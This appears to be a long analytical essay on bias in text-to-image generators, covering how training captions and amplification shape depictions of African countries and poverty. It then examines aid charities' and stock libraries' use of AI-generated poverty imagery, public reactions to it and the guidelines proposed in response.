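Captions could distort the training data even if the photographs were representative. Hoda Heidari's remark to Rest of World about the habits of people who label pictures suggests one way this could happen, since labellers may be quicker to tag a picture "African" if it looks the way they expect Africa to look. None of these studies tested that idea, and it doesn't quite fit LAION, whose captions come from web pages rather than hired labellers.

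People who write for the web, however, tend to mention what their readers would not assume. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that captions in LAION stated the person's gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

Local captions seldom need the word "Mexican", and the same may be true of country names. Basu and colleagues print one caption, "Four Bedroom House In Ntinda For Rent", that doesn't mention Uganda, although Ntinda is a suburb of Kampala. If this is typical, the collection includes ordinary Ugandan houses, but the prompt "a house in Uganda" is poorly connected to them. The researchers' language model could identify the country from "Ntinda", but an image generator may not have learned to.

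### Does the model exaggerate?

Suppose that the houses look run-down in 60% of the training pictures of Nigerian houses and in 95% of the generated ones. The simplest measure of amplification is the ratio, 95/60, or about 1.6. A ratio above 1 means that the trait is more common in the output than in the training pictures. Here the ratio is close to its maximum of 1.67, which it would reach if every generated house looked run-down. The change looks larger when measured by the share of houses in good condition, which falls from 40% to 5%, an eighth of what it was.

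Seshadri and colleagues used a difference instead. For an occupation with a share T of women in the training pictures and G in the generated ones, both as percentages, their measure is:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

The result is positive if the output is further from an even split than the training data is. The hypothetical houses would score 45 − 10 = 35 points.

The researchers studied 62 occupations, with 500 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They first compared these with training pictures whose captions contained the occupation. Then they made the captions and prompts more alike, and most of the amplification disappeared:

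| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

In their engineer example, the model reproduced the part of its training data that resembled the prompt. The prompt did not state a gender, and women made up 10% of the engineers both in the generated pictures and in the training pictures whose captions did not state one. Comparing the generated pictures with all the training pictures of engineers, 25% of which showed women, would suggest that the model had amplified the imbalance.

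The last row slightly overstates how closely the model follows its training data, because a caption that says "female mechanic" almost determines the gender shown in the image. For captions that did not state a gender, the figure was 2.05 points. The researchers left out occupations whose bias changed direction between the training data and the generated images. They studied only gender and occupations, so their numbers do not apply directly to countries, poverty or race.

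The same mismatch could still affect the Nigerian example. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training pictures of Nigerian houses, 600 of the houses are run-down. 400 pictures are captioned simply "house in Nigeria", and 360 of those houses are run-down. The other 600 have captions that name a suburb or describe "a five-bedroom duplex", and 240 of those houses are run-down. Run-down houses make up 60% of the whole set, but 90% of the pictures with captions resembling the prompt. A model that draws 95% of its Nigerian houses as run-down would then be adding 5 points, not 35, and the captions would account for the other 30.

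Image generators may still exaggerate imbalances in their training data. Girrbach and colleagues compared how often various words appeared with pictures of women in LAION-400M with how often Stable Diffusion generated women for the same words. A straight line explained about 64% of the variation between words. The researchers suspect that an S-shaped curve would describe the relationship better, with the model pushing lopsided shares further towards 0 or 100%. But many words that appeared mostly with women in the data still produced mostly men, so the model does not always exaggerate whatever is most common. The same comparison for race gave no clear result because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

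Basu and colleagues measured the loss of variety instead. They generated 250 pictures of each thing in each country and compared them with training pictures that had short captions. The real pictures were 2.7 times as varied on average. Most generated pictures looked reasonably like some real picture from the country, but together they covered almost none of the range of the real ones. A model can do this without making anything up, by repeating a few typical scenes. The researchers acknowledge that part of the gap may come from the prompts, which named only a thing and a country, while the captions often included more detail.

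### More pictures or a different record

In the NPR report on Michigan Public, Teddy Ruge proposes that Africans and others in the Global South supply pictures in bulk, "overwhelming the databases, so that we are also visible". Seshadri and colleagues' results give this idea some support. If a model mostly reproduces the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt, changing those pictures should change the output.

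In a collection with 100 million captions that name a place, 3.7 million of them in Africa, raising Africa's share to 18% would take about 17 million new pictures. Adding enough pictures of a single subject looks much more manageable. A few thousand photographs of ordinary Moroccan kitchens would far outnumber the 144 in Basu and colleagues' sample.

The captions would matter as much as the number of pictures. Another million pictures of houses captioned "in Ntinda" might do little for the prompt "a house in Uganda", so contributors would have to name the country, which local people seldom need to do. Developers who replace web captions with machine-written ones could also lose the country's name, because a concrete house with a metal gate could be in any of dozens of countries. Developers would also have to be willing and legally able to use the pictures. About 80% of the African pictures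 that Naggita and colleagues found on Flickr had the site's default licence, "All Rights Reserved". They recommend collecting pictures locally by hand instead, which is expensive.

Alenichev and colleagues object that repairing datasets would leave the real photographs, and the inequality behind them, unchanged. A developer can give Africa more weight without adding new photographs by using the existing ones more often in training. If Flickr is representative, foreigners took many of those photographs, so this would reinforce the visitors' view in the model. Generated pictures that enter stock libraries could add to the problem if later models are trained on them.

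The objection is weaker against Ruge's proposal, because new photographs by Africans would change the record as well as the dataset. A model trained on millions of pictures of Ugandan suburbs would probably draw better houses, but the old photographs of hungry children would still be in the charities' reports.

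## Generated pictures of poverty in aid campaigns and stock libraries

Since 2023, aid organisations have been publishing generated pictures of poverty and abuse alongside their photographs. Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues called the generated pictures "poverty porn 2.0" in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (2025), a two-page comment in *The Lancet Global Health*. By then Alenichev had gathered more than 100 of these pictures from social media campaigns. The collection shows that some aid campaigns use generated pictures, but not how many campaigns do.

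### More than a hundred images

Alenichev told the Guardian that the images "replicate the visual grammar of poverty", with empty plates and cracked earth. Wilkins, in *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money*, an article on the technology site Futurism, dates the term "poverty porn" to 2007 and contrasts the older pictures, which used a real person's misery to shock viewers in rich countries into giving, with version 2.0, in which the person is invented. The organisation thus avoids the expense and the ethical difficulty of photographing someone who is suffering.

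Wilkins does not describe how Alenichev searched, but according to the 2023 report on Michigan Public, several global-health photographers told him that an image shared by the World Health Organization (WHO) looked generated. A detection program rated it 98% certain to be from Midjourney, and WHO then confirmed this. Searching in this way misses any unlabelled picture that passes for a photograph.

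Calculating how often campaigns use generated pictures also requires the total number of pictures in the campaigns searched. Alenichev's 100 images would be one in ten if that total were 1,000, but one in a thousand if it were 100,000. His collection can't be used to estimate what share of charities' generated pictures rely on poverty, because he was looking for pictures of that kind.

The Saltways, a company that makes films for charities, ran a survey in Britain and found that 16.4% of charities use generated images, according to Charity Digital. *AI-generated imagery in the charity sector…we need to talk*, by the company's founder, Emma Bracegirdle, gives the sample as 116 professionals, plus eleven longer interviews. If the figure means 19 of those 116 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 24%. The question covered AI images in general, so a charity that generated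 a picture of a sunset might count the same as one that generated a picture of a starving child. Bracegirdle also sells the kind of filming that generated pictures could replace.

### Campaigns from 2023 to 2025

The best-documented cases differ in what the pictures showed and why people objected. A dash means the accounts used here don't include that information.

| Organisation | Date | What it published | Its reason | Withdrawn? |
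|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 2023 | A Black child in dirty clothes, alone in a ploughed field | To keep real children away from tobacco and stigma | — |
| Amnesty International | April 2023 | Riot police holding a screaming girl with a Colombian flag | To avoid exposing real protesters | Yes, quickly |
| Charity Right | By March 2024 | Adverts with apparently generated images | — | — |
| A Drop in the Ocean | By March 2024 | The face of a refugee girl in Greece | To protect real children | — |
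| Plan International | By October 2025 | Images for a campaign against child marriage | — | A video was still online after the Guardian's report |
| United Nations | By October 2025 | A video with "re-enactments" of sexual violence in war | — | Yes, after the Guardian made contact |

The WHO picture carried the words "When you smoke, I starve". Other generated pictures in the series showed children of various ethnicities beside smouldering cigarettes. WHO told NPR that it had never used AI images before. It used them here to avoid bringing real children into contact with tobacco products or stigmatising them with language about starvation. Most of the series used real pictures and video because WHO wanted to show the true stories of tobacco farmers and their families.

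This is a sensible reason for not photographing a real child under that slogan, but it does not explain why the generated child was Black, dirty and alone. WHO may have asked for those features, or Midjourney may have added them by default, and only the prompt would show which. The spokesperson agreed with Alenichev that generated images can spread stereotypes and said WHO was "acutely aware" of the problem.

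Amnesty's generated pictures of police violence in Colombia had little to do with poverty. Jumbert, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reported in 2024 that Amnesty had labelled them as generated. Critics still thought they could confuse people, and mainly complained that they put Amnesty's credibility at risk. A human rights organisation needs the public to believe its evidence of police violence. An invented picture of a policeman seizing a girl gives anyone who wants to deny the real violence an easy argument, even if the girl is brave and the label is clear. A more accurate or less stereotyped image of Colombia would have had the same problem.

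New Neuromarketing describes an intense debate on Reddit over adverts by the British charity Charity Right that looked fake. Alenichev's 2024 commentary with the elephant doctor listed both Charity Right and Plan International as users of generated images before the Guardian published its investigation in October 2025.

PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* summarises that investigation and is the source for what happened to the Plan and UN videos. The UN's "re-enactments" were especially risky because they concerned sexual violence, where survivors often struggle to be believed. Filmmakers have long used actors to protect witnesses, and viewers generally understand that practice. Viewers have less experience telling which parts of a generated scene come from a witness and which the software added.

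The case for the technology is stronger in two examples that Jumbert discusses. A Drop in the Ocean, a Norwegian refugee organisation, used the generated girl in a Halloween fundraising appeal, with text explaining that it had chosen an AI image to protect real children. In 2023 the Australian law firm Maurice Blackburn published an online exhibition of generated images about the offshore detention camps on Manus and Nauru. Its lawyers had collected statements from former detainees for a court case that did not go ahead. They wanted the public to hear the statements anyway, and the images did attract attention. Journalists could not enter the camps and detainees could not take pictures, so there were no photographs for the generated images to replace.

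Even so, a witness who describes a crowded room with a broken fan leaves out the walls, the light and the faces of the other people. A picture has to show them, so the image generator fills them in using the defaults that audits measure. An artist would also invent details, but few viewers would mistake a drawing for evidence.

### Misery by search term

Charities can buy AI-generated pictures instead of generating their own. PetaPixel searched for "poverty" on Adobe Stock and Freepik, two large libraries that license pictures to publishers and advertisers, and found scores of AI-generated images. Every image in its screenshot of the Freepik results was AI-generated.

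In *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, Gareth Benest (2025) describes AI-generated pictures sold on stock image sites. Benest is deputy director of the International Broadcasting Trust, a British charity concerned with how the media cover the wider world. The pictures he saw included "Asian children" swimming in rivers of waste, skeletal infants and screaming refugees. The sites also sold white-saviour images of foreign doctors in white coats and of volunteers in baseball caps embracing African children. One seller offered a picture of a mother and child "amidst the chaos of war in Africa" for awareness campaigns, though the café behind them was undamaged.

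These pictures closely resemble the ones that audits get from short prompts, but they are a different kind of evidence because the sellers chose what to ask for and which results to upload. They probably chose scenes they expected to sell, so a white volunteer may appear because the seller asked for one, not because the generator added one by default.

The libraries label the images as AI-generated, so buyers know this, but donors who later see one in an appeal will know only if the charity passes the label on.

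Joaquín Abela, Freepik's chief executive, told the Guardian that customers around the world drive the demand for such images and that controlling it was "like trying to dry the ocean". Demand is hard to control, since a charity refused by one library could go to another or generate the picture itself. But Freepik decides which images it accepts and how it orders search results, so it could show photographs first in searches for "poverty" even if demand stayed the same.

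Adobe did not comment on the Guardian's story. Earlier in 2025 it had denied reports that generated images made up nearly half of its library. Those reports relied on the photographer Robert Kneschke, who estimated that people had uploaded 300 million generated images to Adobe Stock in three years. It had taken photographers 20 years to upload that many photographs.

A large supply of generated poverty images does not prove that many are sold. Few sellers would pay to photograph a refugee camp without expecting buyers, but generating 500 images of one costs almost nothing, and a single sale may cover it. Neither company appears to have published how many poverty images it sells or how many go to charities. Benest says it is unclear how much charities use stock images, though he is confident that more charities are making pictures in-house.

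### The case for a child who does not exist

Some photographs harm the person in them. One client, for example, asked a photographer for a picture of an undressed, malnourished child on a weighing scale. The client could have generated that picture without any child having to undress.

Even a respectfully taken photograph can endanger a refugee. Jumbert points out that facial recognition can pick out one face in a crowd, so a photograph taken at a border may put someone at risk years later. Survivors of war or abuse may also suffer again when a film crew asks them to recount what happened. Bond, the British network of international aid organisations, mostly warns against AI in its article *Artificial authenticity* (2026), but it accepts that generated images can make ethical sense in such cases.

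Consent becomes simpler as well. An invented person can't feel pressured into agreeing or change her mind ten years later.

Generated images are also much cheaper than photographs. Alenichev and colleagues, who criticise the practice, wrote in their 2024 commentary that a photographer's work on one shoot can cost thousands of dollars and that the permits and logistics take several days. A generated image takes minutes. Sadki (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, real racism*, gives illustrative figures of $2,000 a day for a photographer and $50 a month for software, so one day of photography costs as much as 40 months of the subscription. The difference matters more after the large cuts that the American and British governments made to their aid spending in 2025.

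Reda Sadki runs The Geneva Learning Foundation, which trains health workers. In an earlier post on the same subject, he argues that small local groups gain the most from generated pictures. Social media platforms favour organisations that publish pictures constantly, and a group without a communications team can't keep up. He thinks a ban on AI would silence such groups, while rich organisations would go back to their photographers. His foundation uses generated pictures, so he is defending his own practice, but he is also well placed to know why a small organisation uses them.

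Supporters also say generated pictures are better for the environment because no photographer has to fly. This is probably true when the pictures replace a photographer flying from Europe, but the saving is very small when they replace one who lives in the next town.

### What gets lost

The privacy argument is strongest if the only alternative is a close-up of a suffering person's face. A Drop in the Ocean normally photographs refugees from behind or at a distance, which also protects them. Fairpicture, a Swiss company that supplies photographs to charities, lists further options in its *White Paper Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI*, including maps, diagrams and existing pictures whose subjects have renewed their consent. The company has an obvious commercial interest in which options charities choose, but any charity could check whether one of these would meet its needs.

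Benest argues that a generated picture of a child still objectifies the people the child is supposed to represent and exploits their experiences, even if it harms no individual child. Consent rules were never designed for this kind of harm. A Ugandan mother can refuse to let a charity photograph her son, but she has no say over a generated picture of a Ugandan boy in rags, although people may well think of that boy when they meet her son. A generated white-saviour scene conveys as much about who gives help and who receives it as a photographed one.

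A generated picture also can't be testimony. Jumbert argues that humanitarian images have two purposes, to move people and to document what happened, and that invented ones may fail at both. At a February 2026 panel that Sadki describes, the Swiss photographer and AI artist Basil Stücheli said that an AI cannot be in a certain place at a certain time. He expected AI to take over illustration but documentary photography to survive, because it needs someone to be there. Advertising photographs often aren't testimony either, since a picture of a model in a studio doesn't document a real event.

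Generated pictures may lead the public to doubt documentary ones. In early 2024 the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle reported that some widely shared pictures of children sleeping in mud in Gaza were probably generated. Local journalists had documented the terrible conditions there, and Jumbert worries that the fakes made their real pictures easier to reject. Sadki expects a similar problem in his own organisation, which collects photographs from vaccination workers every year and publishes generated images beside them.

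The old clichés are returning just as many organisations have agreed to restrict them. Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, says criticism of white saviours and poverty porn peaked around 2017, when the British charity Comic Relief was sending celebrities to film in poor countries. Around then, the group wrote into its own guidelines that pictures should be positive and not resort to cheap stereotypes. Benest says that many aid organisations now forbid dehumanising photographs of the people they serve. Such rules often protect the person being photographed, so a fundraiser under pressure may conclude, wrongly or at least too conveniently, that they do not apply to a generated picture, which shows no real person.

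Local photographers also stand to lose work. *Recap Inclusive Communication* (2025), published by Partos, the Dutch association of development organisations, summarises a talk Alenichev gave in June 2025. In it, he says that organisations started actively hiring local photographers only in 2020, when the pandemic stopped their usual ones from flying in. He guesses that 85% of the global-health pictures online date from 1980 to 2020 and another 10% from before. If he is right, only about 5% date from the period in which local photographers had a better chance of being hired. These photographers now have to compete with software trained largely on their predecessors' pictures. No published figures show how many commissions they have lost, and they would have lost some to the aid cuts anyway.

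### Blaming the software

Sadki thinks most of this criticism should be aimed at the organisations using AI, writing that "the problem is the user". He argues that aid organisations were sending photographers to find miserable children long before Midjourney, and that an organisation with colonial habits will publish colonial pictures whatever it uses to make them. Banning AI would let it appear to have reformed while it went back to staging the same scenes with a camera. In Fairpicture's white paper, the communications consultant Kate Kardol similarly blames commissioning habits and warns that AI will speed up the production of clichés unless those habits change.

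Some people want charities to publish the prompts behind their generated images. At the February panel, Alenichev asked why charities shouldn't then also publish the briefs they send to photographers, which he said often contain "quite charged language" that organisations would be very uncomfortable disclosing. In his view, a photographer with a list of required scenes works a little like an image generator, having learned from past pictures what the client will accept.

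He also objected to large organisations that now refuse to use AI on ethical grounds, saying they "polluted the datasets that other small organizations are forced to use". "Forced" is too strong, but the complaint has some merit. An organisation that spent forty years publishing photographs of hungry children can afford a good photographer today, while a small group in Kampala gets pictures of huts and rags from a model that those photographs helped to train.

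Sadki is right about the finished campaign, because software can't publish an appeal by itself. Someone at WHO looked at the picture of the child in the field and approved it. An organisation that asked for "Kampala" and got a picture of a hut could likewise have rejected it.

But the audits suggest that generators are not neutral tools, since the Guardian got white volunteers and charity logos without asking for either. Even well-meaning users have to work against such defaults, and may not notice them when they are busy. Sadki himself writes that AI made the old impulse cheaper, faster and easier to act on. If such pictures become forty times cheaper to make, there will probably be more of them, so it seems reasonable to ask developers for better defaults as well as charities for better judgement.

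Both sides mostly assume that pity raises money. Kardol asked at the panel whether organisations that insist on showing a crying child have any data to support this, or are just doing what they have always done. None of the campaigns described here published figures on how much money the generated pictures raised.

### What the public said about the pictures

*Artificial Authenticity*, a March 2026 report by David Girling and Deborah Adesina at the University of East Anglia, examines how people react to such campaigns. They collected 171 generated images from 17 organisations, including Amnesty, Plan, WHO and the conservation group WWF, along with more than 400 public comments on the campaigns.

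Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images (30%), often of children. The environment accounted for 35 images and human rights for 32. Nearly 70% of the images looked like photographs, and 85% had a suitable label. This rate is probably higher than in the sector as a whole, because labelled images are much easier to find. Bracegirdle's conversations with charities' communications teams gave her the impression that most charities using AI images had not disclosed it (*Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone*, 2026).

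The comments were mainly about the technology:

| Subject of the comment | Number | Share of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics or authenticity of AI | 141 | 35% |
| Technical or visual quality | 122 | 31% |
| The humanitarian cause | 80 | 20% |
| Not accounted for | at least 57 | at least 14% |

The first three shares are slightly too high because the exact total is somewhat above 400. At most about two-thirds of the comments concerned AI or the quality of the picture. The published numbers leave out too many comments to support Bond's stronger claim that fewer than one comment in five engaged with the cause and that the rest were about whether the images were real or well made.

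A more serious problem is the lack of a comparison with real photographs. People who comment on a charity's posts may often complain about the charity, argue with one another or discuss the picture. AI made little difference if 25% of comments on ordinary charity photographs concern the cause, but a very large difference if 70% do. Girling and Adesina could have collected comments on photographic campaigns by the same 17 organisations and counted them in the same way.

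Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) reports that the comments came from public social media threads where people had shared AI charity images. Some of those threads may have started as arguments about AI, as the Reddit thread about Charity Right did, which would help explain why AI was the main subject. Commenters in a thread also respond to each other, so 400 comments are weaker evidence than 400 separate survey answers. Fewer than a third of the images were about poverty, so the totals can't show how people react to generated images of poverty in particular. WWF Denmark's critics, for example, were angry about energy use and called its choice of AI for a sustainability campaign "ecocidal".

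According to the university's press release, labels did not protect organisations from a backlash, and when a campaign had no label, commenters concentrated on working out whether the pictures were real. But an unlabelled picture that fooled everyone would have produced no such discussion and might never have entered the study. Labels also have purposes other than avoiding complaints. A donor who gives money because of a picture has a right to know that it isn't a photograph, and may complain because the label made that clear.

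The release also says that donors often reject generated images because they want an "authentic witness", even when the images protect someone's privacy. The comments cannot show this, since nobody knows which commenters donate. Some commenters welcomed AI as a way to protect vulnerable people. *When charities use AI images, the public stops talking about the cause* (2026), a digest of the release, notes that the study did not measure whether the images reduced donations.

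A charity could measure the effect on donations by randomly assigning supporters to receive the same appeal with a photograph, a labelled generated image or a drawing, then comparing what each group gave. Random assignment would avoid the problem of self-selected commenters. Until someone publishes such results for poverty appeals, the East Anglia study is reasonable evidence that generated pictures can start an unwelcome argument, but weak evidence about fundraising.

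### Rules adopted and rules proposed

When Alenichev spoke to the Dutch organisations in June 2025, Partos recorded that no guidelines existed for using AI ethically and that each organisation was working out its own approach. Over the next year, several groups published advice and at least two aid bodies adopted rules.

Health Action International adopted a formal image policy in 2023, prompted by Charani and colleagues' study of global-health photographs. The policy includes a decision tree to help staff avoid bias and stigma. About two years later, the organisation added a section on AI after reading about poverty porn 2.0. The policy's central principle is that pictures of people should be "equitable, accurate, and serve to counter stereotypes", however they are made. DARPE, a website that summarised the Guardian's investigation, reports that Plan International has also issued guidance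 on AI images.

Most of the other documents are recommendations, which charities don't have to follow. Fairpicture launched its white paper in November 2025, and ACT Alliance's *Fully Ai generated images hurt the dignity of communities* (2025) lists the white paper's five main rules. The strictest is never to use AI to fabricate human suffering or people affected by a crisis. The others are to address power and consent in commissioning, adopt a policy that requires disclosure, ask stock libraries about AI content, and pay for stories told by the people who live them.

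Bond's advice of March 2026, based on the East Anglia study, is more permissive than Fairpicture's rule. Bond advises organisations to publish a policy, train their staff, avoid images that look like photographs, involve the communities shown, and tell stories about more than children, poverty and crisis. Fairpicture's rule would have forbidden WHO's starving child, Amnesty's protester and the generated refugee girl from Greece. Under Bond's advice, Amnesty could have used an image of the protester that was clearly a drawing, perhaps after asking Colombians who had been at the protests what it should show.

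Alenichev also prefers pictures that nobody could mistake for photographs. In his talk to the Dutch organisations, he cited a campaign that turned real photographs into artwork, so the setting was real but viewers could see that the pictures had been altered. He also suggested using AI to sketch a scene as part of a photographer's brief. That would keep the photographer in work, but the sketch could contain clichés that the photographer then reproduces.

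A picture that is obviously a drawing won't be mistaken for evidence, but it can still repeat a stereotype, since a watercolour of a white doctor surrounded by Black children is still a white-saviour image. Community review deals with stereotypes better. Girling and Adesina recommend letting local people help write the prompts and approve the final pictures, and building tools for charities that warn of stereotypes. The Ugandan who objected to thatched huts in pictures of Kampala, for example, would have been a useful reviewer. But reviewers would need to be paid, and someone would have to organise the meetings and make new pictures after each objection, which may be too expensive for a small charity that turned to AI because it could not afford a photographer.
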